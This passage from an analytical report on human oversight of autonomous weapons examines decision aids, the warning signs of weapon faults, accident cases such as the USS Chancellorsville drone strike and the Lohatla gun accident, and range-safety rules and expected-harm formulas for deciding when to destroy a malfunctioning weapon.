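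These results make it plausible that well-timed help improves performance. But the air traffic experiment compared performance with and without the automation, so the benefit may have come from the automation rather than from the sensor's timing. A better experiment would include a group that used a button to switch on the same automation. Doing a task faster or better overall also doesn't show that a person knows when to hold fire.

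A deeper problem is that body sensors detect strain, which doesn't show whether an operator is making an error. A sensor on the operator who shot down Flight PS752 might have detected his stress, but not that his launcher's directions were wrong by 107 degrees. Almost anyone aboard the Vincennes would have had a racing heart during the gun battle, including someone who had read the airliner's altitude correctly. Body sensors seem better suited to finding people who are exhausted, ill or unconscious, ideally before their watch begins.

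### Powered suits

In a powered suit, sensors at the joints detect movement, a controller estimates what the wearer is trying to do, and motors add force. Nothing in this process concerns the target, so the suit gives its wearer no information about whether to attack. It could still help the wearer's decisions a little by reducing fatigue.

In 2013, US Special Operations Command announced the best-known attempt at a powered combat suit, the Tactical Assault Light Operator Suit (TALOS), which was to combine armour, a powered frame, displays and communications. The project ended in 2019, when a spokesman said the prototype was "not currently suitable" for close combat. Task & Purpose's *SOCOM's 'Iron Man' suit may be dead* lists ten parts that the command kept for further work, including lighter armour and braces that support the knees and ankles on long marches. The follow-on project focused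 on giving soldiers better information rather than armour.

Another of the ten parts was a device that steadies a soldier's weapon. The command hoped a version for shooting down drones would also detect, track and classify targets. Those functions would make it an assessment tool, so its labels would need the same checks as any other classifier's.

No public trial appears to have measured how a powered suit affects the wearer's decisions, and an operator sitting at a console would gain little from one. No public evidence seems to show that any worn display, sensor or suit improves decisions about lethal force. A useful trial would put trained operators through simulated attacks with friendly and civilian contacts mixed in, some with the aid and some without. It would count both the wrongful attacks and the real threats they missed.

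### Should the aid recommend an attack?

The main argument for allowing recommendations in an operator's helmet display is that they save time. With 13 seconds to act, few people can compare several sources, so software that picks out the most urgent contact may save lives.

The argument against these aids is that people often accept advice they cannot check, as Holbrook and colleagues found when participants had to rely on memory. A helmet display can make checking harder because it draws the advice over the evidence. For example, a red outline around a man may hide the spade he is carrying.

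It therefore seems reasonable to let the aid suggest what to check, such as "friendly troops 40 metres left of the target". It should recommend an attack only where the operator can see the evidence without the marker and has time to look. This may be impossible with an incoming missile, in which case limits set beforehand are a better safeguard than a prompt in the operator's helmet.

### Should the aid lock out an impaired operator?

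An operator who is fainting or has been awake for 30 hours should not be approving attacks, and may be the last to notice the problem. *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications* suggests that a system could use workload estimates to "seize" a task from a pilot when this helps safety or performance.

The obvious objection to an automatic lockout is false alarms. With the hypothetical sensor above, it would remove the operator for 95 minutes when they were fit and 95 minutes when they were overloaded, and it would leave them in charge for 5 minutes while overloaded. A replacement also needs time to understand the situation, and there may be no time for that in a short window.

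A lockout stops the attacks if the operator is in the loop and must approve each one, but if the operator is on the loop and can only intervene, it removes the only person who can stop them. A lockout should therefore never disable the stop control, even for an operator who seems badly impaired. A mistaken stop can be very dangerous under missile attack, but a second operator can reverse it if there is time.

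As a milder option, the aid could reassign routine work and let the operator take it back. The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) had 19 commercial pilots test a cockpit display that can assign tasks according to the pilot's current performance. The pilot can change the assignments by hand. A similar aid for weapon operators could take over radio logs and fuel checks and alert the commander, who would decide whether to replace the operator.

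### Should the aid act if the operator does not respond?

There is good reason to let the weapon fire without a human response when a missile is seconds from a ship, provided the commander authorised this beforehand for that kind of threat. The same reasoning applies to the choice between approval and veto.

Elsewhere, an operator's silence is a poor reason to attack. The operator may be unsure, may not have seen the prompt, or may be wearing a display with a flat battery. The soldiers who tested IVAS complained that it was unreliable, so a fault in the aid is a realistic cause of silence. Body sensors could help identify the cause, though no sensor can show that a silent operator agrees with the attack. A pulse monitor might show that the operator has collapsed, and an eye tracker might show that they never looked at the prompt.

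The aid could safely do more when the automatic action is to hold back. If the operator of a drone hunting lorries does not respond, the aid could alert a second operator and command the drone to break off and circle, which at worst would let a lorry escape. This works only if the drone receives the command and carries it out.

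## How an operator can tell that a weapon has gone wrong

An operator usually learns of a fault when the weapon does something unexpected. Most surprises have a harmless explanation, and they can come from the weapon, the radio link or the operator's screen. A useful check takes a few seconds and distinguishes a faulty weapon from a working one.

### Five signs and a quick check for each

The earliest sign is often that the weapon doesn't follow a command, as when the operator tells a drone to turn and it appears to fly straight on. But the command may not have arrived, or the drone may have turned while the screen still shows its old course. The quickest check is to send the command again and look for the drone's acknowledgement. If the drone acknowledges the command and still flies straight, it is probably faulty. If no acknowledgement comes, a problem with the communication link is more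 likely.

The operator's console can also be at fault. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that an American Reaper drone crashed in November 2015 after the crew at a second ground station tried to take control without calibrating their equipment for that aircraft. The Reaper went into reverse thrust and stalled. If a weapon misbehaves just after an operator takes it over, the operator should therefore suspect the console first.

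Next, the weapon may leave its assigned area. It may be avoiding an obstacle or flying a stored route home, or somebody may have moved the boundary without updating the operator's map. The operator can compare its path with the stored routes and then order a small change of heading. If the weapon turns as ordered, the operator still has control and can correct the map later. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, stopped following its directions and flew towards Washington. According to AVweb's *Fallout From The Runaway DC UAV*, commanders were considering whether to shoot it down when its operators regained control after about 20 minutes. That was enough time for many attempts to regain control, whereas a missile flying at a ship may allow only one.

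A more alarming sign is a target outside the permitted type, such as a bus when the task is to find rocket launchers. The operator should order the weapon to hold before checking whether the drone's camera is only following the bus or the commander has changed the list of targets, because the check may take longer than the attack. The operator should then compare the target with a source that the weapon does not use. In the USS Gettysburg case, the friendly marker on the target was evidence of this kind, but the officer running the watch did not act on it. Holding fire is harder when real missiles are arriving, but the marker was a strong reason to do it.

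An operator who loses the link to a weapon can no longer test it by giving it orders. Hills, jamming or a broken antenna can all cut the link, and many drones are designed to circle or fly home when that happens. If every weapon on the same antenna goes silent at once, the likely cause is the antenna or jamming. If only one goes silent, the operator can ask a radar crew whether it is following its lost-link route. If it is, the weapon is probably working as designed.

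The last sign is a disagreement between an outside sensor and the weapon's telemetry, the data it sends about itself. Often one report is older than the other, so the operator should compare their times first. On a straight course, a delay produces a steady gap between the two positions. A growing gap suggests that the weapon's navigation is drifting or that an enemy is feeding it a false position. The outside sensor can also be wrong, as the misaligned launcher near Tehran was in 2020, so a third source is worth checking if there is time.

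The signs can appear in a different order, and they aren't always independent. For instance, a weapon that has lost its link will also fail to respond to commands, so seeing both signs is hardly stronger evidence than seeing one.

### USS Chancellorsville, November 2013

On 16 November 2013, the cruiser USS Chancellorsville was practising tracking a simulated missile off Point Mugu, California, so the crew did not expect to fire. A team ashore flew a BQM-74E target drone, about 4 metres long and weighing some 200 kg, straight at the ship and was supposed to turn it away before it arrived.

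USNI News published the Navy's investigation report, dated 28 March 2014. *Chancellorsville Drone Strike Accident* (2019), a post on Navy Matters, a blog that is often harsh about the Navy, quotes it at length. The investigators found that the system controlling the drone used crowded radio frequencies and had the wrong settings, which flooded its network with messages and made it unstable. The team knew that the system had failed or behaved abnormally several times that day. According to NBC San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship*, the team launched the drone anyway and did not tell the ship.

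When the team ordered the drone to turn, it kept going. The ship's crew could see it coming, but they could explain this as something they had seen in earlier exercises, when drones seemed to keep approaching on the screen even after they had turned away. Radar software can do this when it loses a contact, because it keeps drawing the predicted path for a while in case the contact reappears. Engineers call this coasting. A retired systems engineer explains in the blog's comments that a sharp turn can make tracking software lose a contact. He had not worked on this ship's radar, but his account fits what the crew had seen before.

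The ship's Close-In Weapon System, a radar-guided gun for last-second defence, then recommended firing. Its operator called this out in the combat information center but did not repeat it over the internal control net. Only the captain, the tactical action officer and the air warfare coordinator could authorise a shot. The coordinator heard the call but did not act on it. The exercise script had no step for shooting at the drone with this gun and no procedure for checking whether the drone was still inbound after the planned turn.

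Many sailors also believed that hitting such a drone within two nautical miles would shower the ship with fragments. The investigators wanted the Navy to find out whether that was true. It is unclear whether the belief stopped anyone from firing that day.

The drone hit the ship at 13:14:00, made a hole about a metre wide and started a fire. Two sailors suffered minor burns, and repairs cost about $30 million.

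The test conductor called "Rogue Drone", the phrase meant to warn the ship, at 13:14:17. The blog Navy Matters puts this warning 17 seconds after the impact, and the times it quotes from the Navy's report support this if both times came from the same clock. Claims Journal's *Human Error Partly to Blame for Naval Drone Crash* also says that Point Mugu was slow to react, but NBC San Diego blames people aboard the ship for the missing alert. Navy Matters seems more reliable because it quotes the report directly. The crew's separate failure to act on the gun's recommendation may explain the confusion.

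Even a call at the moment of impact would have been too late. At its top speed of 515 knots, or 265 metres per second, the drone would cover two nautical miles in 14 seconds. Suppose the gun had to stop it 1 km from the ship, and the system and its shells needed 4 seconds (both figures are invented). A crew warned when the drone was two nautical miles away would then have had about 6 seconds to decide, by the decision-window formula. That warning would have had to come 14 seconds before impact, 31 seconds earlier than the actual one.

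Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, wrote that virtually everyone involved had thought a collision extremely unlikely. He found that "false confidence in the system" made people slower to recognise the problem and to act on it. He criticised the team ashore, but also held that the captain had the means and the duty to defend his ship. The Navy took administrative action against the captain and three of his officers. The captain could have prepared his crew better, but the people who knew most about the faulty control system had told him nothing.

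### When to raise the alarm

An alarm that sounds as soon as a drone seems slow to turn will often be false. A later alarm is more likely to be right, but it leaves the crew less time to act.

In an invented example based on the Chancellorsville figures, the team orders the turn when the drone is 5 km from the ship. The crew then has about 11 seconds to decide whether to fire before it is too late. Working drones take 4 seconds on average to turn visibly, but about one in six takes more than 6 seconds.

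| Alarm if no turn is visible after | False alarms in 1,000 normal runs | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 500 | 7 s |
| 6 s | 159 | 5 s |
| 8 s | 23 | 3 s |
| 10 s | 1 | 1 s |

None of these options is very good. At 6 seconds, the crew hears a false alarm in about one run in six and will soon stop taking the alarm seriously. At 10 seconds, the alarm is nearly always reliable but almost useless. Ordering the turn 2 km earlier would add 7.5 seconds to every row without causing any more false alarms. It would make the exercise a little less realistic, but that seems acceptable.

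The rarer faults are, the less likely a warning is to be right. An alarm at 8 seconds is right about 4% of the time if one run in 1,000 goes wrong, but about 31% of the time if the control system has been failing all day and the true rate is one in 100. The team at Point Mugu could have given the ship's crew much more reason to believe any sign of trouble, without losing any time, by reporting the earlier faults.

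The crew can use an early alarm to ready the gun and alert the captain, then fire only if the drone is still coming when the 11 seconds run out. By then, only about one working drone in 5,000 would not have turned. A false early alarm therefore does much less harm, as long as people keep responding to alarms. Real delays won't follow such a regular pattern, so a range would have to measure its own.

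Designers face the same choice in the tracking software. The retired engineer points out that software which allows for every possible movement needs stronger evidence before it declares a track, or it will raise too many false alarms. Engineers therefore tune it to the movements they expect, so it can miss unexpected ones.

### Lohatla, October 2007

The operator may have no time for any check. On 12 October 2007, South African soldiers at the Lohatla training centre were firing at ground targets with eight 35 mm anti-aircraft guns, which stood in a row 20 metres apart. Defence minister Lekota (2007) gave parliament the official account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*. The gun at the right-hand end stopped firing, and technicians repaired it while the others carried on, which was normal practice. When its crew resumed firing, it swung completely to the left and fired a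 burst along the row, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

The guns were on manual that day, a mode in which the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrel in place, so they were not choosing their own targets as an autonomous weapon would. The case is still relevant because a computerised gun moved when nobody had ordered it to, with people standing beside it.

Accounts disagree about how many shots the gun fired and how long the burst lasted. The minister's published statement gives 15 to 20 shots in under a second, and Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports him as saying the burst lasted one-eighth of a second. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. Guns of this type fire roughly nine shots a second from each barrel, so 15 to 20 shots from one barrel would have taken about two seconds. An early newspaper story,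 repeated in Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), described hundreds of shells and an officer trying to stop the gun. If the official account is right, the burst was over before anyone could have done much to stop it.

The military's board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. It found that the connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken (Semono, 2008, *Lekota*). Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the minister said that the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board and the police ruled out software and human negligence as causes.

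Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades for South Africa's air defence artillery in the 1990s, disagreed. He told ITWeb soon after the accident that he had seen one of these guns go out of control several times during trials. The testers had strung a rope between two steel poles to hold it, and the gun knocked the poles down. He suspected the software and a lack of safeguards to make the gun fail safely. After the board reported, he argued that someone had been negligent, because there appeared to have been no end-stops in place to physically block the gun from turning too far.

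The sheared pins are good evidence for a mechanical cause, and the manual setting makes a software fault less likely. But Young's point about end-stops doesn't depend on software. Even if a pin broke, a working end-stop could still have kept the barrel pointing down the range. The broken connection explains the swing better than it explains why nobody had blocked the gun from swinging that far. Outsiders could not easily settle the cause because the full report was still unpublished under a later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*.

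The stoppage was the crews' only warning, and it may have been unrelated to the broken part. Still, a crew can treat a repaired gun as suspect until it has moved and fired safely with nobody beside it. Inspectors might have found some of the ten sheared pins if they had looked for them beforehand.

### The Navy's uncrewed boats, 2025

In July 2025 the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off California when one of them stalled. Reuters reports that officials were trying to fix a software glitch when another boat hit the stalled one from the side, jumped over its deck and crashed back into the water. Saronic and BlackSea Technologies made the boats, and DroneXL's *US Navy drone boat program faces crashes* (2025) identifies BlackSea's as the moving one. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the stalled boat adrift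 as the other approaches at high speed.

A few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly sped up. The support boat capsized, and its captain went into the water but declined medical attention. The Independent's *The US Navy is spending millions on testing new drone technology* attributes both accidents to software problems and human error.

In the collision, the obvious fault was on the boat that had stopped, but the danger came from the one still moving. That boat may have been operating as instructed but failed to detect the stopped one. Public accounts do not settle this, but either way, when one machine in a group fails, it is sensible to stop the others nearby before trying to repair the failed one. The towing accident calls for a different check. A boat being towed looks switched off, so before the tow begins, somebody should confirm that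 its engine cannot start.

### Why people are slow to call a fault

The people in these accidents reasonably expected normal behaviour, because the drones had always turned away before and a towed boat does not normally accelerate. Such expectations may become less useful as machines vary their behaviour more. *Navy Demonstrates AI Autonomy on BQM-177A Target* (Naval Aviation News, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Shield AI, working with the Navy, flew two target drones at the Point Mugu range to demonstrate AI-based autonomy, including software for complex manoeuvres. An observer who doesn't know which way a drone will turn next cannot easily spot a wrong turn, but can more easily see when the drone crosses a line that it must never cross.

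It was also unclear who could declare a fault. On the Chancellorsville, the gun's operator received a recommendation to fire but had no authority to act on it, and the ship was relying on people ashore for a warning. Newer units may have the same problem. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an exercise in which an autonomous swarm sank a retired American warship. The exercise showed that the Navy had no dedicated robotics coordinators at the platform level. Somebody on each ship could presumably still call a fault, but a crew should not have to work out who during the last 6 seconds. Clearer authority could hardly have stopped the two-second burst at Lohatla, however.

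The Point Mugu range had a phrase, "rogue drone", but the ship's script did not tie it to a distance or to an action by the gun crew. A better script might have whoever first notices that the drone is still inbound at 4 km call "rogue drone", after which the gun's operator may fire without asking. On the earlier figures, that would leave about 7 seconds. Crews would need to rehearse the script aloud, including runs where the drone really does keep coming, so that the phrase is familiar when a fault occurs. No experiment shows how much time this would save, but trying it with target drones would risk little, because a mistaken call wastes one drone. For a weapon that is defending people, the script should make the crew's first response reversible if there is time.

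## When and how to destroy one's own weapon

An operator who thinks a weapon has gone wrong has to decide how far to go in stopping it. Ordering it to circle does almost no harm if it turns out to be working, but a badly faulty weapon may not respond. A missile can stop a weapon that doesn't respond to orders, but the wreckage falls on whatever is below. It therefore makes sense to start with the mildest measure and move to a harsher one while there is still time for the harsher one to work. Most publicly known experience is with remotely piloted aircraft rather than autonomous weapons, but the ways of stopping them are largely the same.

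### From a hold order to a missile

The mildest measure is to order the weapon to hold fire, circle or return to base. This usually takes a few seconds, but the radio link, the weapon's computer and its controls all have to work, so the fault that prompted the order may also prevent the weapon from carrying it out. The operator can give the order at the first doubt, unless the weapon is defending people against an incoming missile.

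The operator may also be able to make the armament safe, for example by sending a command that stops a warhead's fuse from firing. This is about as quick as a hold order, but the safety device has to work independently of whatever has failed. Even with its warhead made safe, the weapon is still a heavy object moving at speed. The target drone that hit the USS Chancellorsville in 2013 had no warhead, but it started a fire and burned two sailors.

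If commands have no effect, the operator can rely on the weapon's lost-link routine, which makes it circle or fly home, or switch off the link on purpose to trigger it. The routine can take minutes or hours. It fails if the weapon's navigation is broken or gives a false position, or if the stored route is no longer safe, for example because people have moved in under it.

Cutting the power is faster, and it requires only that someone can reach a switch or that the weapon still receives the command. It suits a gun or a ground vehicle. A small rotor drone drops almost at once. If it were flying at 15 metres per second, 100 metres up, it would fall for about 4.5 seconds and land roughly 70 metres ahead. A fixed-wing aircraft glides instead. *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) reports that when the engine of an American Reaper failed in August 2025,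 its pilot guided it for nearly 10 minutes without power. At 70 metres per second, a glide that long would cover about 42 km, so cutting the engine is a poor way to keep such an aircraft from reaching a nearby town.

Flight termination means deliberately bringing down an aircraft or missile. Depending on the design, the command may fire charges that break up the vehicle, move its control surfaces so that it spins, or open a parachute. The process takes a few seconds, plus the time the vehicle or its wreckage takes to fall. The termination system's receiver, battery and mechanism have to keep working after the original fault, so engineers try to keep them separate from the main radio and flight computer. If the termination system and the main radio share an antenna, a broken antenna can disable both the weapon's controls and the means of destroying it.

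Shooting the weapon down doesn't depend on any of the weapon's own systems working, so it is the main option when every command has failed. It requires a gun, missile battery or fighter within reach, and a crew that can tell the faulty weapon from nearby friendly aircraft. A nearby battery may fire within seconds, while a fighter may take many minutes to arrive. The shot may miss, or damage the weapon without destroying it.

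The US Air Force used a fighter to bring down one of its own Reaper drones over Afghanistan on 13 September 2009. According to the Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, controllers had lost control of the Reaper on a combat mission, and it stayed on a course that would take it out of Afghan airspace. It hit a mountainside in a remote area of the north. The Air Force had no reports of civilian injuries or damage.

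The official account doesn't explain how the crew brought the Reaper down. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* does, citing a New York Times report on leaked Pentagon documents. The armed Reaper was heading for Tajikistan, and its controllers in the United States had repeatedly failed to regain control. As a last resort, an F-15E fighter took off from Bagram Airfield and fired a missile that knocked out the Reaper's engine. The controller then regained control at the last minute and steered the Reaper into a mountain.

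If the leaked account is right, the missile damaged the aircraft but did not destroy it, and the controller used a radio link that had seemed dead to choose the crash site. Operators should therefore keep trying to regain control even after somebody else has fired. If a damaged aircraft still responds to commands, they can bring it down somewhere empty.

### A weapon on the ground

Troops may have to demolish a weapon that has come down where they cannot safely recover it. They can place charges on it if they can reach it safely, or have an aircraft bomb it if it is clearly visible from the air. Either method can take minutes to days and can leave explosives or secret parts intact. Approaching the weapon on foot may be the most dangerous part, because after one failure its fuse may be about to fail too.

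Two Israeli reservists, Nadav Kali and Ofek Moalem, died beside a crashed drone near Beit Hanoun in northern Gaza on 24 September 2026. They were flying small explosive drones called Atalef, or "Bat", from an army post. The Times of Israel's *Two reservists killed in IDF drone explosion accident during operations in Gaza* describes the Atalef as a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers using video from its camera. The first drone carried out its mission, and the second crashed inside the post.

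Early accounts differ on how the drone crashed and what happened next. The Times of Israel reports that it crashed during take-off, while JNS's *Two IDF reservists killed in Gaza drone explosion* reports that it unexpectedly flew back towards the troops. Israel National News, citing the radio station Galei Tzahal, reports that it probably hit a cable or pole as it took off. The soldiers then switched off the remote control, which should have prevented the charge from exploding, and decided to move the drone away from the other troops. Nobody called a bomb disposal team, and the drone exploded while the soldiers were carrying it.

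The Israeli military does not yet seem to know what caused the explosion. *IDF extends attack-drone freeze after explosion killed two reservists* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the military extended its suspension of attack drones to 4 October. Investigators were looking at a possible technical fault and thought interference by Hamas unlikely. No final findings appear to be public.

The Jerusalem Post's *IDF drone involved in recent fatal accident has history of failures*, citing the broadcaster N12, reports that drones of this type had already failed to detonate at least seven times. In three other incidents, all in 2025, they exploded while troops were examining them. An army engineering unit had then issued guidelines telling soldiers not to approach or move a fallen drone and to call bomb disposal. Public accounts do not establish whether Kali and Moalem had seen the guidelines.

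According to N12, three of ten failed drones exploded while being examined. The true share may be lower, since troops may not report every harmless dud, but carrying one would be reasonable only if the share were far lower. The two soldiers were trying to protect the others in the post, but moving people away from the drone would probably have protected them at less risk, unless leaving the post would have exposed them to enemy fire.

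Switching off a controller stops new commands from reaching the drone, but the explosive is still there, and the fuse may still have power. An operator should therefore treat a fallen weapon as armed even when its safety device appears to have worked.

### How launch sites decide

Rocket launch sites have the most developed procedures for destroying one's own vehicle, because a rocket that veers off course can threaten a town within a minute or two. Engineers call this work range safety. It depends on settling three things before launch: how to predict where the wreckage will land, where it must not land, and what the safety officer will do in each kind of failure.

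During the flight, a computer keeps calculating the predicted impact point, which is where the vehicle would land if its engine stopped at that moment. As a rough example, wreckage from an aircraft in level flight at 9,000 metres takes about 43 seconds to fall, ignoring air resistance. If the aircraft was flying at 70 metres per second, the wreckage would land about 3 km ahead. Real wreckage spreads out because heavy pieces travel further and the wind carries light ones, so planners work with an area around the point.

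Planners also draw lines on the map that the predicted impact point must not cross. If the point reaches a line, the safety officer destroys the rocket, even if the rocket is still over empty sea. The lines have to be some distance from the places they protect. Under *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), guidance from the FAA, the US agency that licenses commercial launches, planners allow for delays in hardware, software and communications, and for the time the safety officer takes to decide. The guidance also covers limits on altitude, compass direction and flight path angle. Some lines have a gate, a stretch that a rocket may cross only if it is flying normally.

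The rules also cover a loss of tracking, when nobody knows where the rocket is. Planners calculate the shortest time in which it could get from its last known position to somewhere dangerous. If tracking has not returned by then, the safety officer ends the flight, even though the rocket may be working normally. CustomsMobile's *Flight rules* reprints the American law for experimental rockets, which simply requires the operator to "abort the flight if it would endanger the public".

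The FAA guidance adds that an abort should never increase the risk. For example, a rocket passing over a village on its way to the sea may do less harm if the safety officer waits another ten seconds before destroying it.

In an automatic system, a computer aboard the vehicle stores the lines and rules and ends the flight without waiting for a command. This removes the radio link and the safety officer's decision time, so the lines can be closer to the towns. However, if the system has the wrong position, it can destroy a healthy vehicle or let a faulty one through, so it needs its own reliable navigation.

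Much of this would suit an autonomous weapon. Before launch, a commander can use a population map to draw such lines and add them to the weapon's other limits. The operator then only has to watch whether the predicted impact point reaches a line, so nobody has to weigh an expensive aircraft against strangers' lives in the last few seconds.

The rule for lost tracking transfers less well to war. A launch site can clear the area in advance and rarely faces an enemy. In war, an enemy who knows that a drone destroys itself after two minutes without a signal can destroy every such drone in range by jamming for two minutes. False position signals could have the same effect. A weapon that may have to fly through jamming therefore needs a longer limit or a safe route to fly while it has no signal. Either option leaves a faulty weapon in the air for longer. The commander could set a short limit near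 towns and a long one over empty ground.

### The latest moment

The operator needs to know how long recovery attempts can continue before it is too late to destroy the weapon safely. Suppose an aircraft is L metres from a town and flying straight at it at speed v. Its wreckage would travel d metres forward, and a termination command takes c seconds to work. The time left, T, is:

T = (L − d)/v − c

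In an invented example, the aircraft is 20 km from the town and flying at 70 metres per second. Its wreckage would travel 3 km, and the command takes 5 seconds. The aircraft will take about 243 seconds to cover the 17 km to the last safe point, so the operator has about 238 seconds to send the command.

If each attempt to regain control takes 60 seconds, the operator can make three. A fourth would end 2 seconds too late. After the third, 58 seconds remain, which is useful because the first termination command may also fail. Small changes in the situation can cost an attempt or more:

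| Invented case | Time left | Attempts of 60 s |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 238 s | 3 |
| Wreckage may travel 5 km | 209 s | 3 |
| A superior takes 60 s to give permission | 178 s | 2 |
| Aircraft flies at 100 m/s, wreckage travels 4.3 km | 152 s | 2 |
| Operator notices the fault at 10 km | 95 s | 1 |

The attempts should differ. If each has an independent 40% chance of success, at least one of three will succeed 78% of the time. But if the aircraft's main antenna is broken, sending the same command through it three times is no better than sending it once. The operator could try a second ground station next, and then a satellite link if the aircraft has one.

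The slower the method of destruction, the earlier commanders must decide to use it. Suppose the only way to stop the aircraft is a fighter that needs 10 minutes to reach it. The aircraft covers 42 km in that time, so the fighter must leave while the aircraft is at least 45 km from the town, and 20 km is far too late. Commanders should send the fighter while the operator is still trying to regain control, since they can call it back if the operator succeeds.

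The formula assumes the aircraft flies straight and the ground before the town is empty. If the aircraft could turn towards a closer village, L has to be the distance to that village. If the only empty stretch ends 8 km before the town, the latest safe moment to destroy the aircraft is when its wreckage would land at the end of that stretch.

### When destruction costs fewer lives

The latest moment tells the operator how long the option lasts, but not whether to use it. Let p be the chance that the weapon is out of control and H the number of deaths to expect if an out-of-control weapon carries on. Leaving it alone then costs p × H expected deaths. Let e be the chance that destruction works and D the expected deaths from attempting it, whether from falling wreckage or because people lose the weapon's protection. Attempting it costs D plus the harm from the cases where it fails, which is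 p × (1 − e) × H. Attempting it is better when:

p × e × H > D

Suppose H is 2 and e is 0.9. If the wreckage would fall on nearly empty ground and D is 0.02, destroying the weapon saves lives on average once p exceeds about 1%. If the wreckage would fall on a village and D is 0.5, p has to exceed about 28%.

| Expected deaths if the weapon carries on, H (invented, with e at 0.9) | Threshold for p if D is 0.02 | Threshold for p if D is 0.5 |
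|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% | Never worth it |
| 2 | 1% | 28% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 3% |

An operator cannot do these sums during an emergency, and the inputs are guesses. But staff can do them beforehand for each part of the map and reduce them to simple instructions, such as "terminate at the first sign of a fault over the desert, but only after two failed checks over the valley". Launch planners do something similar. A launch company can satisfy the FAA's rules on very harmful accidents without a flight-abort system by showing either that its vehicle is reliable enough (a low p) or that a failure would cause few enough casualties (a low H).

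The 1% threshold is correct if only lives count, even though it means destroying a weapon that is probably fine. But suppose p is 2% and the weapon costs $23.6 million, the value the Air Force gave for the Reaper it lost in August 2025. Each destruction saves 0.016 lives on average, so commanders would destroy about 62 aircraft, worth nearly $1.5 billion, to save one life. Spending that money on better antennas or a second radio could probably save more lives. So when the weapon is over empty ground and the latest moment is still some way off, it seems reasonable to wait for stronger evidence than the formula requires.

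Tests on healthy weapons give too high a value for e, because some faults also damage the termination system. If half the faults that make the weapon disobey also disable its termination receiver, e falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the threshold over the village rises from 28% to 56%.

That calculation counts D whether or not destruction works, which is right for a missile fired over a village, because a missile that misses also comes down somewhere. It is too strict for a radio command that either destroys the weapon or does nothing. A failed command adds no harm, so e drops out and the operator only has to judge whether p × H exceeds D. An unreliable termination system is therefore a reason to prepare a fighter as well, but not a reason to delay sending the command.

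### Waiting for information

An operator who waits another minute may learn that the weapon is working, or may recover it. Suppose the operator already knows that a drone is out of control, and each one-minute attempt has a 50% chance of recovering it. H is 2 and e is 0.9, as before. Destroying the drone now, over empty ground, leads to 0.22 expected deaths, of which 0.02 come from wreckage and 0.2 from the chance that destruction fails. If the ground stays empty for another minute, trying once to recover the drone and destroying it only if that fails halves this to 0.11.

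The operator should instead destroy the drone at once if it will be over a village by then and that will be the last chance to bring it down. The attempt fails half the time, and destroying the drone over the village would then cause 0.7 expected deaths, so waiting would cause an average of 0.35 deaths.

Waiting is also worse if the means of destruction may stop working, which is why the FAA guidance covers aborting a flight before the safety system fails. If e would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 within the minute because the termination battery was running down, waiting over empty ground would add 0.51 expected deaths instead of 0.11. An armed weapon may also attack someone during the wait. In the first case, waiting saves only 0.11 expected deaths, so it is a mistake if the expected deaths from an attack during that minute are higher.

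Waiting is therefore worthwhile mainly when the weapon is harmless for the moment, the ground ahead of it is empty, and the operator has a specific check or recovery attempt to make. An operator who has run out of things to try gains nothing by waiting longer.

### Lost evidence and capture

Destroying a weapon may also destroy the evidence of what went wrong, as happened with a Reaper that lost its engine on 31 August 2025. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes the attempts to save it. The crew were flying the aircraft from South Dakota, and it was returning to base after about 19 hours in the air in the Middle East region. Two automatic attempts to restart the engine failed, and so did a manual one. The crew judged they had enough altitude for a second manual attempt, which their checklist did not require, but that failed too.

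A liaison officer then told the crew to land as softly as possible to preserve the aircraft. They changed the landing site a few times to limit the damage and avoid populated areas. They lost the radio link below 2,000 feet, so they had to settle on a site by then. The Reaper came down near the chosen spot, still carrying its weapons, and its landing gear collapsed. Nobody was hurt. US forces removed the sensitive equipment and demolished the rest.

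The investigators therefore had no engine to examine, only data logs. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, reproduced the pattern of fuel flow in a laboratory by suddenly closing a valve. The board concluded that a wire had rubbed through inside the fuel control unit and cut off the fuel. This is plausible, but the unit itself could have confirmed it. Confirmation matters for other Reapers because the standard inspection leaves the unit's top cover on, so inspectors would not see such a wire. If troops have time to remove secret equipment, they may also have time to remove the part that probably failed, or at least photograph it.

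Forces usually destroy their own weapons to prevent their capture. According to White, US forces commonly bomb disabled aircraft for this reason, as they did with two special operations planes in Iran in April 2026. But destroying a weapon in the air may not prevent its capture, as Russia found on 5 October 2024 with its S-70, a prototype combat drone weighing more than 20 tonnes.

Some facts about the loss of the S-70 are well established. BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* describes video of two vapour trails near Kostyantynivka in eastern Ukraine. An object sped from one trail towards the other, and an orange flash appeared. Ukrainians found the S-70's wreckage in territory they held. The War Zone's *Russia's S-70 Hunter Flying Wing Drone Downed In Ukraine* reports that photographs show it fell in a residential area and set a house on fire.

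Who fired, and why, is less certain. ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east* reported that day that a Ukrainian official had first claimed his country's forces shot down a Russian warplane. Analysts told the BBC that the Russians had most likely lost control of the drone, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming, and the second trail appeared to come from a Russian Su-57 fighter. Kyiv Post cites radio intercepts in which the fighter's pilot could not regain control of the drone and was ordered to shoot it down before it entered Ukrainian-controlled airspace. Neither government had commented officially when the BBC published its account.

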